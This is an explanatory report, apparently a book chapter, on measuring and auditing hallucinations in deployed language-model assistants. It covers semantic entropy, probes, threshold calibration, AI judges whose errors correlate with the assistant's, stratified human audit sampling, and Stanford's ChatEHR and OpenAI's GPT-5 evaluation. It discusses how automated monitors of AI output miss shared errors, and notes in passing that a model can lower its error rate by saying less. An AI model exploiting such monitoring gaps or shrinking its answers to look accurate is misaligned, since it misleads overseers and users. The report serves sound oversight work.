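Suppose the insurer asks its assistant ten times how long a customer has to report water damage. It answers 30 days six times, 60 days three times and 90 days once. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten answers give 30 days in different words, they form one group and the entropy is zero. The entropy is also zero if the assistant keeps retrieving last year's policy and wrongly answers 60 days every time.

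According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2024 result was that semantic entropy detects only a subset of hallucinations, called confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. The method can't distinguish an error the model makes every time from something the model knows.

Models often repeat the same error across sampled answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, tested detection methods on seven sets of questions with four models. Of the questions that produced a hallucination, between 39% (on a set of ambiguous questions) and 99% (on financial summaries) had sampled answers that all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy was zero in all of these cases.

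A common measure for comparing such methods is AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven sets, and was no better than chance on several of them. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which two smaller models had given a probability of at least 95%. On these, agreement between repeated answers scored 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for the other.

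Disagreement can also cause false alarms, since a vague question may have several correct answers. Biswas and Vernier estimate that regenerating answers often multiplies costs by five to ten, which is why Datadog chose a judge instead. The insurer might reserve this method for questions where its assistant found no relevant document, so a judge would have nothing to compare the answer with.

### Word probabilities

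A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If an insurer's assistant gave "30" a probability of 0.55 and "60" a probability of 0.40 when stating a deadline, it could easily have written the other number, and the insurer might want to check the answer. Software can score a whole answer by averaging the probabilities of its tokens or taking the lowest one.

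A low probability may reflect a choice of wording, such as "You have" or "The deadline is", rather than doubt about the facts. A false answer can also have a high probability. Pawar and colleagues measured token uncertainty in hallucinations that the model repeated every time. Depending on the question set, 21% to 56% of these hallucinations looked more certain than the median sound answer. Even so, the measure worked better than semantic entropy for GPT-5.4, with scores from 0.56 to 0.81.

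Model providers decide which probabilities to release, so the ones a check needs may be unavailable. Pawar and colleagues requested the five most likely tokens at each position, but GPT-5.4's service returned only one.

An operator can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability it assigns to "True". This takes one more pass through the model. The check still relies on the model that made the mistake, and it is poor at catching the errors that matter most here.

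### Probes inside the model

As a model writes, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which activation patterns tend to accompany wrong answers. It can detect signs of an error that do not appear in the text or the token probabilities.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this on questions about company accounts, where software could grade the numerical answers. The main set, FinQA, had about 6,100 questions. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered each question once. Wang then drew eight more answers from each model to every question it had got wrong and to a sample of those it had got right. Wang counted an original answer as confident if all eight later answers agreed with it. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

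On those confident answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best score from token probabilities or the model's own true-or-false verdict. A probe trained on a model with random weights still reached about 0.63 over all answers, apparently by using surface features of the text, so comparing the probe with 0.5 overstates its real gain. The probe's advantage was especially large for calculation errors, where the model found the right figures but used them wrongly. The insurer's assistant makes this kind of mistake when it takes 80% of the whole repair bill before subtracting $500.

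Wang also calculated how much the probe would help a team that can review only 20% of answers. For Qwen3-8B, the 20% of answers the probe ranked most suspicious contained 45% of all errors, compared with 37% for the model's own true-or-false verdict and 20% for random selection. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did no better than a combination of the simpler signals.

These results may not carry over to the insurer. Wang tested only small models and numerical answers. When a probe trained on one set of financial questions was used on the other set, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, often to below that of the simpler signals, so the insurer would have to train its own probe on labelled insurance answers.

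Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes a long answer. Their best probe scored 0.90 on Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. The probe caught 72% of the invented items at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones.

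Those scores measure agreement with imperfect labels that Claude 4 Sonnet produced by searching the web. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text from Wikipedia to test the labeller, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probes look for invented items, so they may miss a false connection between real ones, such as citing section 9 for the 30-day deadline. When the researchers used a probe to stop doubtful answers, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the method not yet reliable enough for production.

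They also found that probes worked almost as well on text written by other models, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. This could help operators who rent a closed model and cannot see its activations. The insurer could pass its assistant's answers through an open model with a probe attached, though it would have to run that second model.

### Setting the threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which the software flags an answer. The table shows three possible thresholds for the insurer's check, with invented but plausible error rates. The review time assumes four minutes per answer.

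| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers flagged | Flags that are right | Hallucinations missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 99% | 4,360 | 55% | 1,600 | 291 hours |
| Middle | 80% | 95% | 13,000 | 25% | 800 | 867 hours |
| Loose | 90% | 88% | 27,120 | 13% | 400 | 1,808 hours |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches 400 more hallucinations but adds 14,120 answers to the queue. Reviewers would find one hallucination in 35 of those extra answers, little better than the one in 50 they would find by picking at random.

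Instead of guessing at a threshold, the insurer can calibrate it on answers that people have already labelled. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method called conformal risk control. Suppose low scores are suspicious and the software flags anything below a threshold λ. The insurer takes *n* sound answers, calculates the share *R*(λ) that each possible threshold would wrongly flag, and chooses the highest threshold for which

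*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the false alarm rate it is willing to accept. With 999 sound answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. The extra 1 / (*n* + 1) is a safety margin for the limited size of the sample.

This keeps the expected false alarm rate at or below 5%, averaged over all the calibration samples the insurer might have drawn. An unlucky sample can still produce a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small, chosen share of possible samples. The stricter version flags fewer answers, so it misses more bad ones.

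The insurer can limit the share of missed hallucinations in the same way, but it needs a sample of hallucinated answers to do so. If 2% of answers are hallucinated, its staff would have to review about 5,000 random answers to find 100.

A check can meet a limit on false alarms and still miss most hallucinations. Software that flagged 5% of answers at random would meet a 5% limit but catch only 5% of the hallucinations. In a test on mathematics problems by Schirmer and colleagues, a separate model trained to verify each step caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, at a false alarm rate of about 30%. A check based on the token probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions caught about half.

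The guarantee also assumes that the calibration answers come from the same mix as the live ones. The check may be less accurate on the questions that customers ask after a storm. If its specificity fell from 95% to 90%, false alarms would double to 19,600 a month at the same threshold. A new model or a revised policy can have a similar effect, so the insurer should recalibrate with fresh labelled answers after any such change.

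### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, calls using AI to check AI "an accident waiting to happen". The worry is that models learn from similar data and so may make the same errors, which the checker would then approve.

There is good evidence that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater among models from the same company and among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more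 capable.

Adding more judges does not get rid of the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, which is close to deciding whether a passage supports a claim. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% expected of independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as the majority vote or better on all three datasets. People disagreed about many of these sentence pairs too, so the accuracy figures may be lower than they would be for clear policy questions.

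Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that if two checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the insurer runs two checks that each miss 20% of its 4,000 hallucinated answers. If their errors were independent, 160 answers would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, about 390 would, and with 0.26, about 326. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations with one type of probe, for pairs of models from the same family and from different families respectively. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and only slightly lower, 8.9%, for different-family pairs. With another type of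 probe, it was 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Two accurate checkers from one family may therefore work better than two weaker ones from different families.

Asking a different model can be more useful than asking the same model again. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) found that pooling answers from several models substantially outperformed resampling one model for many of the combinations it tried. Another method, which takes less computation, has a second model read the answer once and measures how improbable the wording is under that model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) presents this method as a complement to resampling and does not claim that it is always better.

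Giving the judge outside documents addresses the objection more directly. Kim and colleagues tested what models know without looking anything up, but a judge given the policy does not have to rely on the same faulty memory. Kohli's results suggest that it can still misread the policy in the same way as the assistant. It also needs the right policy, so the insurer should look up the version in force separately instead of passing on whatever the assistant retrieved.

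Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared mistakes without an answer key. The operator gives two checkers a claim and its opposite in separate requests, for example that the deadline is at most 30 days and that it is more than 30 days. If both checkers accept both claims, each has made a mistake. After the researchers corrected for the checkers' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It could not expose the rest because at least one checker had consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

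## Choosing which answers people review, and estimating the error rate from them

An automatic check flags suspicious answers for the insurer, but people still have to read some answers, including ones the check did not flag, to find out how many are wrong. The insurer can afford to have staff read only a few hundred of its 200,000 answers a month, so it matters how it picks them. An audit sample is a set of answers from production traffic, picked for human review by a rule that lets the insurer calculate the chance each answer had of being picked.

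A supervisor who reads the first 400 answers of the month might see only answers from the morning after a storm. A simple way to sample at random is to have the logging software give every answer a random number between 0 and 1 and send reviewers those with numbers below 0.002. That yields about 400 answers a month, spread over all hours and topics.

### Random samples and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every answer is equally likely to be selected, so the share of hallucinated answers in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in all traffic. A targeted sample favours answers that are likely to be wrong, such as those a check flagged or a customer complained about.

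Reviewing the answers most likely to be wrong finds far more errors per hour than reviewing a random sample. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026), three language models translated 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of an ancient Buddhist canon, and stronger models scored the translations for risk. In a test set of 3,000 translations, the 10% scored as riskiest contained 81.6% of the errors that a panel of models, not people, had classified as major. A random 10% would have contained about a tenth of them.

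But the share of errors in a targeted sample can be much higher than the system's overall error rate. About 25% of the insurer's flagged answers are hallucinated, compared with about 2% of all its answers.

The share of errors in the queue also doesn't show whether the assistant is getting better or worse. With the same assistant, 55%, 25% and 13% of flagged answers were hallucinated under the strict, middle and loose thresholds described earlier. If the insurer switched from the middle threshold to the strict one, the error share would more than double, but customers would receive as many wrong answers as before.

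### How precise a random sample is

Suppose reviewers read 400 random answers and find eight hallucinated. The estimated rate is 2%, but another 400 answers might have contained five or twelve. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a share *p* found in *n* answers, the Wilson interval, which works well for small shares, runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

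where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 400, the centre is 2.46% and the margin is 1.44 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.9%. If the insurer repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. For the insurer, this one means somewhere between 2,000 and 7,800 hallucinated answers a month.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here yields 0.6% to 3.4%. It fails when reviewers find no errors, because the margin is then zero, implying that the error rate is certainly zero.

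When reviewers find no errors in a random sample, they can still estimate how high the true error rate might be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% confidence limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the insurer's reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 2,000 hallucinated answers a month.

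Meta has the same difficulty when it estimates how often people on Facebook and Instagram see content that breaks its rules. According to Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), some violations are so rare that reviewers do not find enough examples for a precise estimate, so the company gives only an upper limit. The page's example is terrorist propaganda, with a limit of 0.04% of views, or four in 10,000. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check a simple random sample of 7,500 views and find no such content to support a limit that low.

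To estimate an error rate near *p* to within a margin *d*, the insurer needs to review about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² answers.

| Margin around a 2% rate | Answers to review | Time at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 percentage point | 753 | 50 hours |
| ±0.5 points | 3,012 | 201 hours |
| ±0.25 points | 12,047 | 803 hours |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews. The volume of traffic hardly matters, because a random sample of 753 answers gives about as precise an estimate for two million answers as for 200,000.

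### Sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately

The insurer can get a better estimate from the same number of reviews if it uses its automatic check to divide the traffic. In stratified sampling, the operator splits the answers into groups, or strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by the group's share of all traffic. If group *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of the traffic, and reviewers find a share *p*ₕ of its *n*ₕ sampled answers to be hallucinated, then

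estimated rate = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ

and

standard error = √(Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ).

The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate. (The exact formula has a small correction for the share of each group that people review, which makes little difference here.)

Suppose reviewers read 300 of the month's 13,000 flagged answers and 300 of its 187,000 unflagged ones. They find 74 hallucinated answers in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample.

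| Group | Share of traffic | Hallucinated in sample | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6.5% | 74 of 300 (24.7%) | 1.60 points |
| Unflagged | 93.5% | 1 of 300 (0.33%) | 0.31 points |
| All answers | 100% | | 1.9% |

The weighted estimate of the error rate is 1.9%, or about 3,830 answers a month, with a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points. Ignoring the weights would give 75 errors in 600 answers, or 12.5%. A simple random sample of 600 would have a standard error of 0.56 points, and the insurer would have to review about 1,500 random answers to match the stratified sample's precision. The stratified sample also finds 75 hallucinated answers for staff to correct, compared with about 12 in a random 600.

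An inaccurate check makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped models' answers to multiple-choice questions by how confident the models said they were. Several of the models greatly overstated their chances of being right. The estimates were still sound because the method used confidence only to group the answers, then sampled randomly within each group and weighted the results by the group's size.

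How the insurer divides its reviews between the groups also affects precision. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of 8,000 answers from GPT-5.5, of which 80.5% were correct, using 200 human labels each time. The typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every confidence group got the same number of labels. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.46 points, and the best possible division, called Neyman allocation, reduced it to 2.41. Neyman allocation gives each group a number of reviews proportional to *W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), so large groups and groups with a mix of right and wrong answers get more.

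The insurer should not copy the proportional rule, however. With the rates in its sample, 600 reviews would give these results:

| Method | Flagged answers reviewed | Unflagged answers reviewed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, no weighting | About 39 | About 561 | 0.56 points |
| Proportional | 39 | 561 | 0.50 points |
| Equal | 300 | 300 | 0.35 points |
| Neyman | 205 | 395 | 0.33 points |

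Equal division did badly for Choi and colleagues because it used many labels on tiny groups, while errors were common enough in the large groups to need close attention. The insurer has only two groups, and almost all the answers in the larger one are sound. The Neyman division is slightly better than the equal one, but the insurer can't calculate it without rough error rates for both groups. It could start with an equal split and adjust the following month.

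If the check produces a score instead of a flag, the insurer can make each answer's chance of selection rise with its score. Every answer must have some chance of selection, however low its score. The insurer then counts each hallucinated answer in the sample as one divided by its chance of selection. The two-group example uses the same arithmetic, with each flagged answer in the sample standing for about 43 answers and each unflagged one for about 623. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) traces this approach to classical survey statistics and notes that Meta has released open-source software for it.

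### Why the unflagged answers need review

Reviewers found only one error in 300 unflagged answers, but that error represents about 620 of the insurer's estimated 3,830 hallucinated answers. An operator with too few reviewers will be tempted to skip this group. If the insurer did so, it would have no evidence about unflagged answers, and the assistant could appear to have improved when the check had only become worse at spotting hallucinations.

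Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports that, of the hate speech Meta removed, its software had found more than 97% before any user reported it. The company said that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and preferred to measure how much hate speech people saw.

*SynthAVE* (2026) shows how much treating unreviewed answers as correct can understate the error rate. The project generated labels for online shopping products automatically and had a panel of language models check them. The panel disputed 11.1% of the labels, and about two thirds of those turned out to be wrong. Counting only these errors gave an overall error rate of 7.4%. Experts then audited 400 of the undisputed labels and found no errors in 100 on which the panel had been unanimous and 12 in 300 on which it had been split. Weighting these results by each group's share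 of the labels raised the estimated overall error rate to 9.5%. Even that may be too low, because by the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 labels is compatible with an error rate of 3% among the unanimous labels, which would add about another percentage point.

The insurer's estimate for its unflagged answers is also imprecise. The Wilson interval for one error in 300 runs from about 0.06% to 1.9%, so the check could have missed between about 110 and 3,500 hallucinations. If reviewers had found no errors in that group, the estimate for the whole system would have been 1.6%, and if they had found two, it would have been 2.2%. The check's true error rates imply 800 hallucinations among the 187,000 unflagged answers, which gives a 28% chance that 300 reviews will find none. The insurer could get a more precise estimate by pooling several months of reviews of unflagged answers, provided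 the assistant and the check did not change during that time.

### How many answers operators review

There is no standard number of answers for people to review. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It found that good practice for monitoring AI systems in use was still at an early stage. The open questions it listed included how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks. CHAI, a coalition of health organisations that work on AI, publishes a template for evaluating AI-written hospital discharge summaries. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* describes many measures to use before deployment but leaves blank the entries for methods and metrics after deployment.

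*Not in My Backyard* (2025) studies software that labels posts about homelessness, which officials and charities in South Bend, Indiana, planned to use. It proposes that people check about 200 items per review cycle, at least quarterly when the labels feed public dashboards, and again whenever the model, the prompt or the set of labels changes. For a label that applies to 5% of posts, 200 items should include about ten examples. At the insurer's 2% rate, 200 random answers would include about four hallucinations, and the confidence interval would run from 0.8% to 5.0%. Reviewers might detect a very high error rate with that sample, but they could not distinguish a good month from a mediocre one.

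Some operators instead review a fixed percentage of traffic, which is a poor way to size a human audit. A 10% sample of the insurer's answers would be 20,000 a month and take more than 1,300 hours to read. At a small company with 500 answers a month, a 10% sample would be 50 answers, and reviewers would expect to find one hallucination among them.

Software can reduce the number of human reviews, though often by less than one might hope. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, considers a design in which a language model rates every item and people rate a random subset. The human ratings correct the model's, so the estimate stays valid even if the model is unreliable. Suppose a study without the model would need *n*\* human ratings, and let ρ be the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones. However many items the model rates, the study will still need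 at least

*n*\*(1 − ρ²)

human ratings. In Kim's example, *n*\* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70. If the model rates 2,000 items, people have to rate only 65 of them, close to the minimum of 60.

For the insurer's check, ρ² is only about 0.18 because three quarters of its flags are false alarms. With this design, the insurer would still need at least about 490 random reviews instead of 600. It gains much more by reviewing a larger share of the flagged answers, as in the equal split above.

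Another option is to have a model judge thousands of answers and use human labels only to measure and correct for its mistakes. Choi and colleagues calculated whether this would need fewer human labels than a plain random audit. It did for only 6 of 56 pairings of an answering model with a judge on text questions, and for none on questions with images, even before counting the cost of the model calls. Many judges accepted too many wrong answers, so a small error in measuring their mistakes became a large error in the final estimate.

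### Answers, conversations and customers

The insurer also has to decide whether to randomly sample individual claims within answers or whole answers. Sampling claims gives the claim-level error rate, but it saves less time than it seems to, because a reviewer usually has to read the rest of the answer to understand one claim. Sampling whole answers gives the response-level rate, which is the 2% the insurer tracks.

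Some answers are wrong only in light of an earlier message. If a customer mentions that the house has stood empty for two months and then asks about a burst pipe, "Your policy covers burst pipes" is false for that customer. Reviewers therefore need to see the earlier messages, even if the insurer samples single answers.

Sampling whole conversations, or all of one customer's answers, is convenient because the reviewer looks up the policy only once. But answers to the same customer tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra one adds less information. The formula given earlier for judges with correlated errors applies here too. If the errors in one customer's answers have a correlation of 0.2, four answers from each of 100 customers give only about as much information as 250 answers from different customers. The insurer should use this smaller number when it calculates an interval, or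 the interval will be too narrow.

A customer who asks about the same deadline ten times and gets the wrong date each time adds ten hallucinated answers to the total but is one misled person. Suppose the insurer's 4,000 hallucinated answers a month go out among 80,000 customers. If each went to a different customer, 5% of customers were misled. If 1,000 customers received four each, 1.25% were. The response-level rate is 2% in both cases, so an insurer that wants to know how many people it misled has to sample customers rather than answers.

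Meta samples views instead of posts for a similar reason. A post that breaks the rules may reach nobody or a million people, and the company assumes harm is proportional to the number of views.

### Dangerous topics and private answers

A random sample may contain very few answers on the topics where a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's monthly answers concern whether a late payment has ended a customer's cover. A random sample of 400 answers would include about two of them. The insurer can treat this topic as a separate group and review 300 of its answers each month, which takes 20 hours. Because the topic makes up only 0.5% of traffic, its result will barely change the overall rate, so the insurer should report it separately. Even if reviewers find no errors in the 300, customers could still be getting about ten wrong answers on the topic each month.

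This plan and the 600 general reviews together take about 60 hours a month, a little over a third of a full-time reviewer's hours. Long policies or difficult claims could easily increase the total.

Reviewers will also see private information, since customers describe burglaries, illnesses and debts to the assistant. After drawing the sample, the insurer can remove names, addresses and policy numbers before anyone reads the answers. But it has to keep the details the correct answer depends on. If the software blanks out every date, for example, a reviewer cannot tell whether a 30-day or a 60-day deadline applied. The insurer could instead attach the right version of the policy to each answer before removing the customer's details.

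Reviewers may not be allowed to see some answers, perhaps because the customer refused human review. The sample then provides no evidence about those answers. Meta's prevalence figures, for instance, leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Choi and colleagues show how to calculate the worst case. If reviewers can't see 5% of the insurer's answers and 2% of the others are hallucinated, the overall rate is at least 1.9%, if none of the hidden answers are hallucinated, and at most 6.9%, if they all are. The true rate is probably near 2%, but to conclude that, the insurer would have to assume that the hidden answers resemble the rest, which is doubtful if customers refuse review mainly for complicated or sensitive claims.

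### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, offers an unusually detailed account of sampling from a system in daily use. It built ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask a language model questions about a patient's entire medical record. A pilot began in January 2025 with 15 users and grew to 150. On September 9, 2025, Stanford opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians, who first had to watch a training video that told them to verify the answers. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 people completed the training and became routine users, and that they held 23,000 sessions in the first three months.

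Shah and colleagues had used MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks covering 121 types of task, to help choose the models. Benchmarks also worked well for ChatEHR's seven automations, which each run a fixed prompt for one purpose, such as finding patients who might need hospice care. The team could write test cases with correct answers for each automation and rerun them whenever a model changed.

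In the chat window, by contrast, clinicians could ask anything. The team sorted their questions into 849 kinds of medical task, and only ten of the twenty most common matched a task in MedHELM. Shah and colleagues concluded that no set of benchmarks could anticipate every use of such a system. They also couldn't rely on users to report mistakes, because only about 5% gave any feedback. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a similar assistant at a European hospital, where feedback declined once the pilot ended and the tool became routine.

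The Stanford team therefore sampled 10% of the conversations held between September 9 and December 1, which gave 1,649 conversations with 2,387 responses. The team checked only the 719 responses that were summaries, the most common medical task.

Software checked the summaries using a method adapted from VeriFact. It cut each summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters. For each piece of the summary, it retrieved up to 200 pieces of the record closest to it in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the record supported every clinically relevant fact in that piece, and briefly explained any problem. A second prompt sorted the problems into hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradicted it.

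The summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. Under the broad definition that suits the insurer, all 2.33 of these unsupported claims would count as hallucinations. Half of the summaries had at least two unsupported claims. The team's manual review in the pilot had found similar problems, mostly errors in the order of events, mixed-up numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, and misreadings of the overall plan of care.

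These figures are averages per summary, so they are not comparable with the insurer's 2%. They also depend heavily on the judge. If the relevant part of a long record was not among the 200 retrieved pieces, Gemini could count a true statement as unsupported. The chart supported most of the claims that Duke's automatic judge flagged. The count may also have missed some errors where several occurred close together, because Gemini's explanations were only one or two sentences long. Clinicians could look for both problems by checking a random subset of the summaries, including some in which Gemini found no errors.

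The sample shows little about the other 70% of responses, such as answers to specific questions about a patient's treatment. During the pilot, a month's sample of 447 summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims each. It is hard to say whether summaries improved after that, because Shah and colleagues give no margin of error for either average, and the much larger group of users after September may have asked for different kinds of summary.

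ChatEHR's gateway to the language models logs every request, which makes this kind of sampling possible. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), researchers also study anonymised logs from the chat tool to learn how clinicians use it and where it falls short. The logs are now much larger, with Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page listing more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026. If clinicians reviewed a few hundred summaries by hand, their estimate of the error rate would be about as precise now as one from the same number of summaries in the first three months.

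## How far human and automatic labels can be trusted

An error rate from an audit sample is only as reliable as its labels. Two careful reviewers can disagree about the same answer, and a model that labels answers also makes mistakes. Even a small share of wrong labels can distort the rate when hallucinations are rare. If the insurer's reviewers caught every hallucination but also marked 1% of the sound answers as hallucinations, they would report a rate of about 3% instead of the true 2%.

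### What a reviewer does with an answer

The reviewer needs the customer's question, the earlier messages, the assistant's answer and the policy in force for that customer. The reviewer should not know whether the automatic check flagged the answer, because people look harder for a fault when they expect one. The insurer can mix flagged and unflagged answers in one queue and separate them after the review.

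Reviewers judge each claim using a rubric, a written set of labelling rules. The insurer's rubric could add a fourth label, "cannot tell", to the three verdicts used for checking citations (supported, contradicted or not mentioned). The rubric also has to cover borderline cases, such as an answer that gives the customer "about a month" when the policy sets 30 days, because otherwise each reviewer will label them differently.

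The reviewer also grades the severity of each hallucinated claim. The insurer might grade a wrong closing time as minor, a mistake that costs the customer money as serious, and a mistake that makes them lose their cover as critical. Reviewers can agree on such consequences more easily than on whether an error is "significant".

The "cannot tell" label stops reviewers from guessing, and the insurer should report how often they use it. If reviewers check 400 random answers, find hallucinations in eight and cannot judge another six, the sample's hallucination rate is between 2.0% and 3.5%. A claims specialist may be able to settle some of the six.

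A second reviewer then labels some of the same answers without seeing the first reviewer's labels. Labeling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers this way would take the insurer about 13 hours. The unflagged answers are included because rechecking only those the first reviewer marked as hallucinated would remove false alarms but never find a missed hallucination, so the reported rate could only fall.

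When the two reviewers disagree, a third person adjudicates by reading both sets of reasons and deciding. The insurer should keep the original labels, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show how reliable each reviewer was alone. It can also add the disputed case to the rubric.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose two reviewers both read the 300 flagged answers in the insurer's sample.

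| | Second reviewer: hallucinated | Second reviewer: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: hallucinated** | 60 | 15 |
| **First reviewer: sound** | 15 | 210 |

They agree on 270 of the 300 answers, or 90%. But they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer marks 25% of the answers as hallucinated, so by chance they would agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 62.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

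Raw agreement is especially misleading in a random sample of traffic. Suppose two reviewers read the same 300 random answers and each marks six as hallucinated, but only three of the six are the same. They agree on 98% of the answers, yet kappa is 0.49. A reviewer who marked every answer as sound without reading it would also agree with a colleague about 98% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.

Measured agreement on hallucinations varies with how detailed the judgement is. In RAGTruth, the labelled dataset Datadog used to test its judge, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but only 78.8% of the passages they marked. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study, one annotator accepted only 62% of the high overstatement scores. These are raw percentages, and the share of hallucinated items differed between the studies, so they can't be used to tell which task was harder.

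### OpenAI's evaluation of ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the best-known attempt to measure hallucinations on realistic traffic. OpenAI had its models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A grader, another language model with web access, then extracted factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors.

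| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

By these figures, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower claim-level error rate than o3 and 78% fewer responses with a major error. The reductions for gpt-5-main relative to GPT-4o were 26% and 44%. A model can lower its error rate by saying less, which makes the count of correct claims in the last column of OpenAI's chart useful. Both new models gave slightly fewer correct claims per response than their predecessors, but the drop was far too small to explain the improvement.

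To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess extracted claims. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. The company took this as grounds for trusting the grader.

That is reasonable evidence that the grader was useful, but it does not show how accurate the percentages are. People assessed only the claims the grader extracted, so the test could not detect errors in parts of an answer the grader skipped. OpenAI also reviewed its own grader's disagreements and did not report how many it decided each way.

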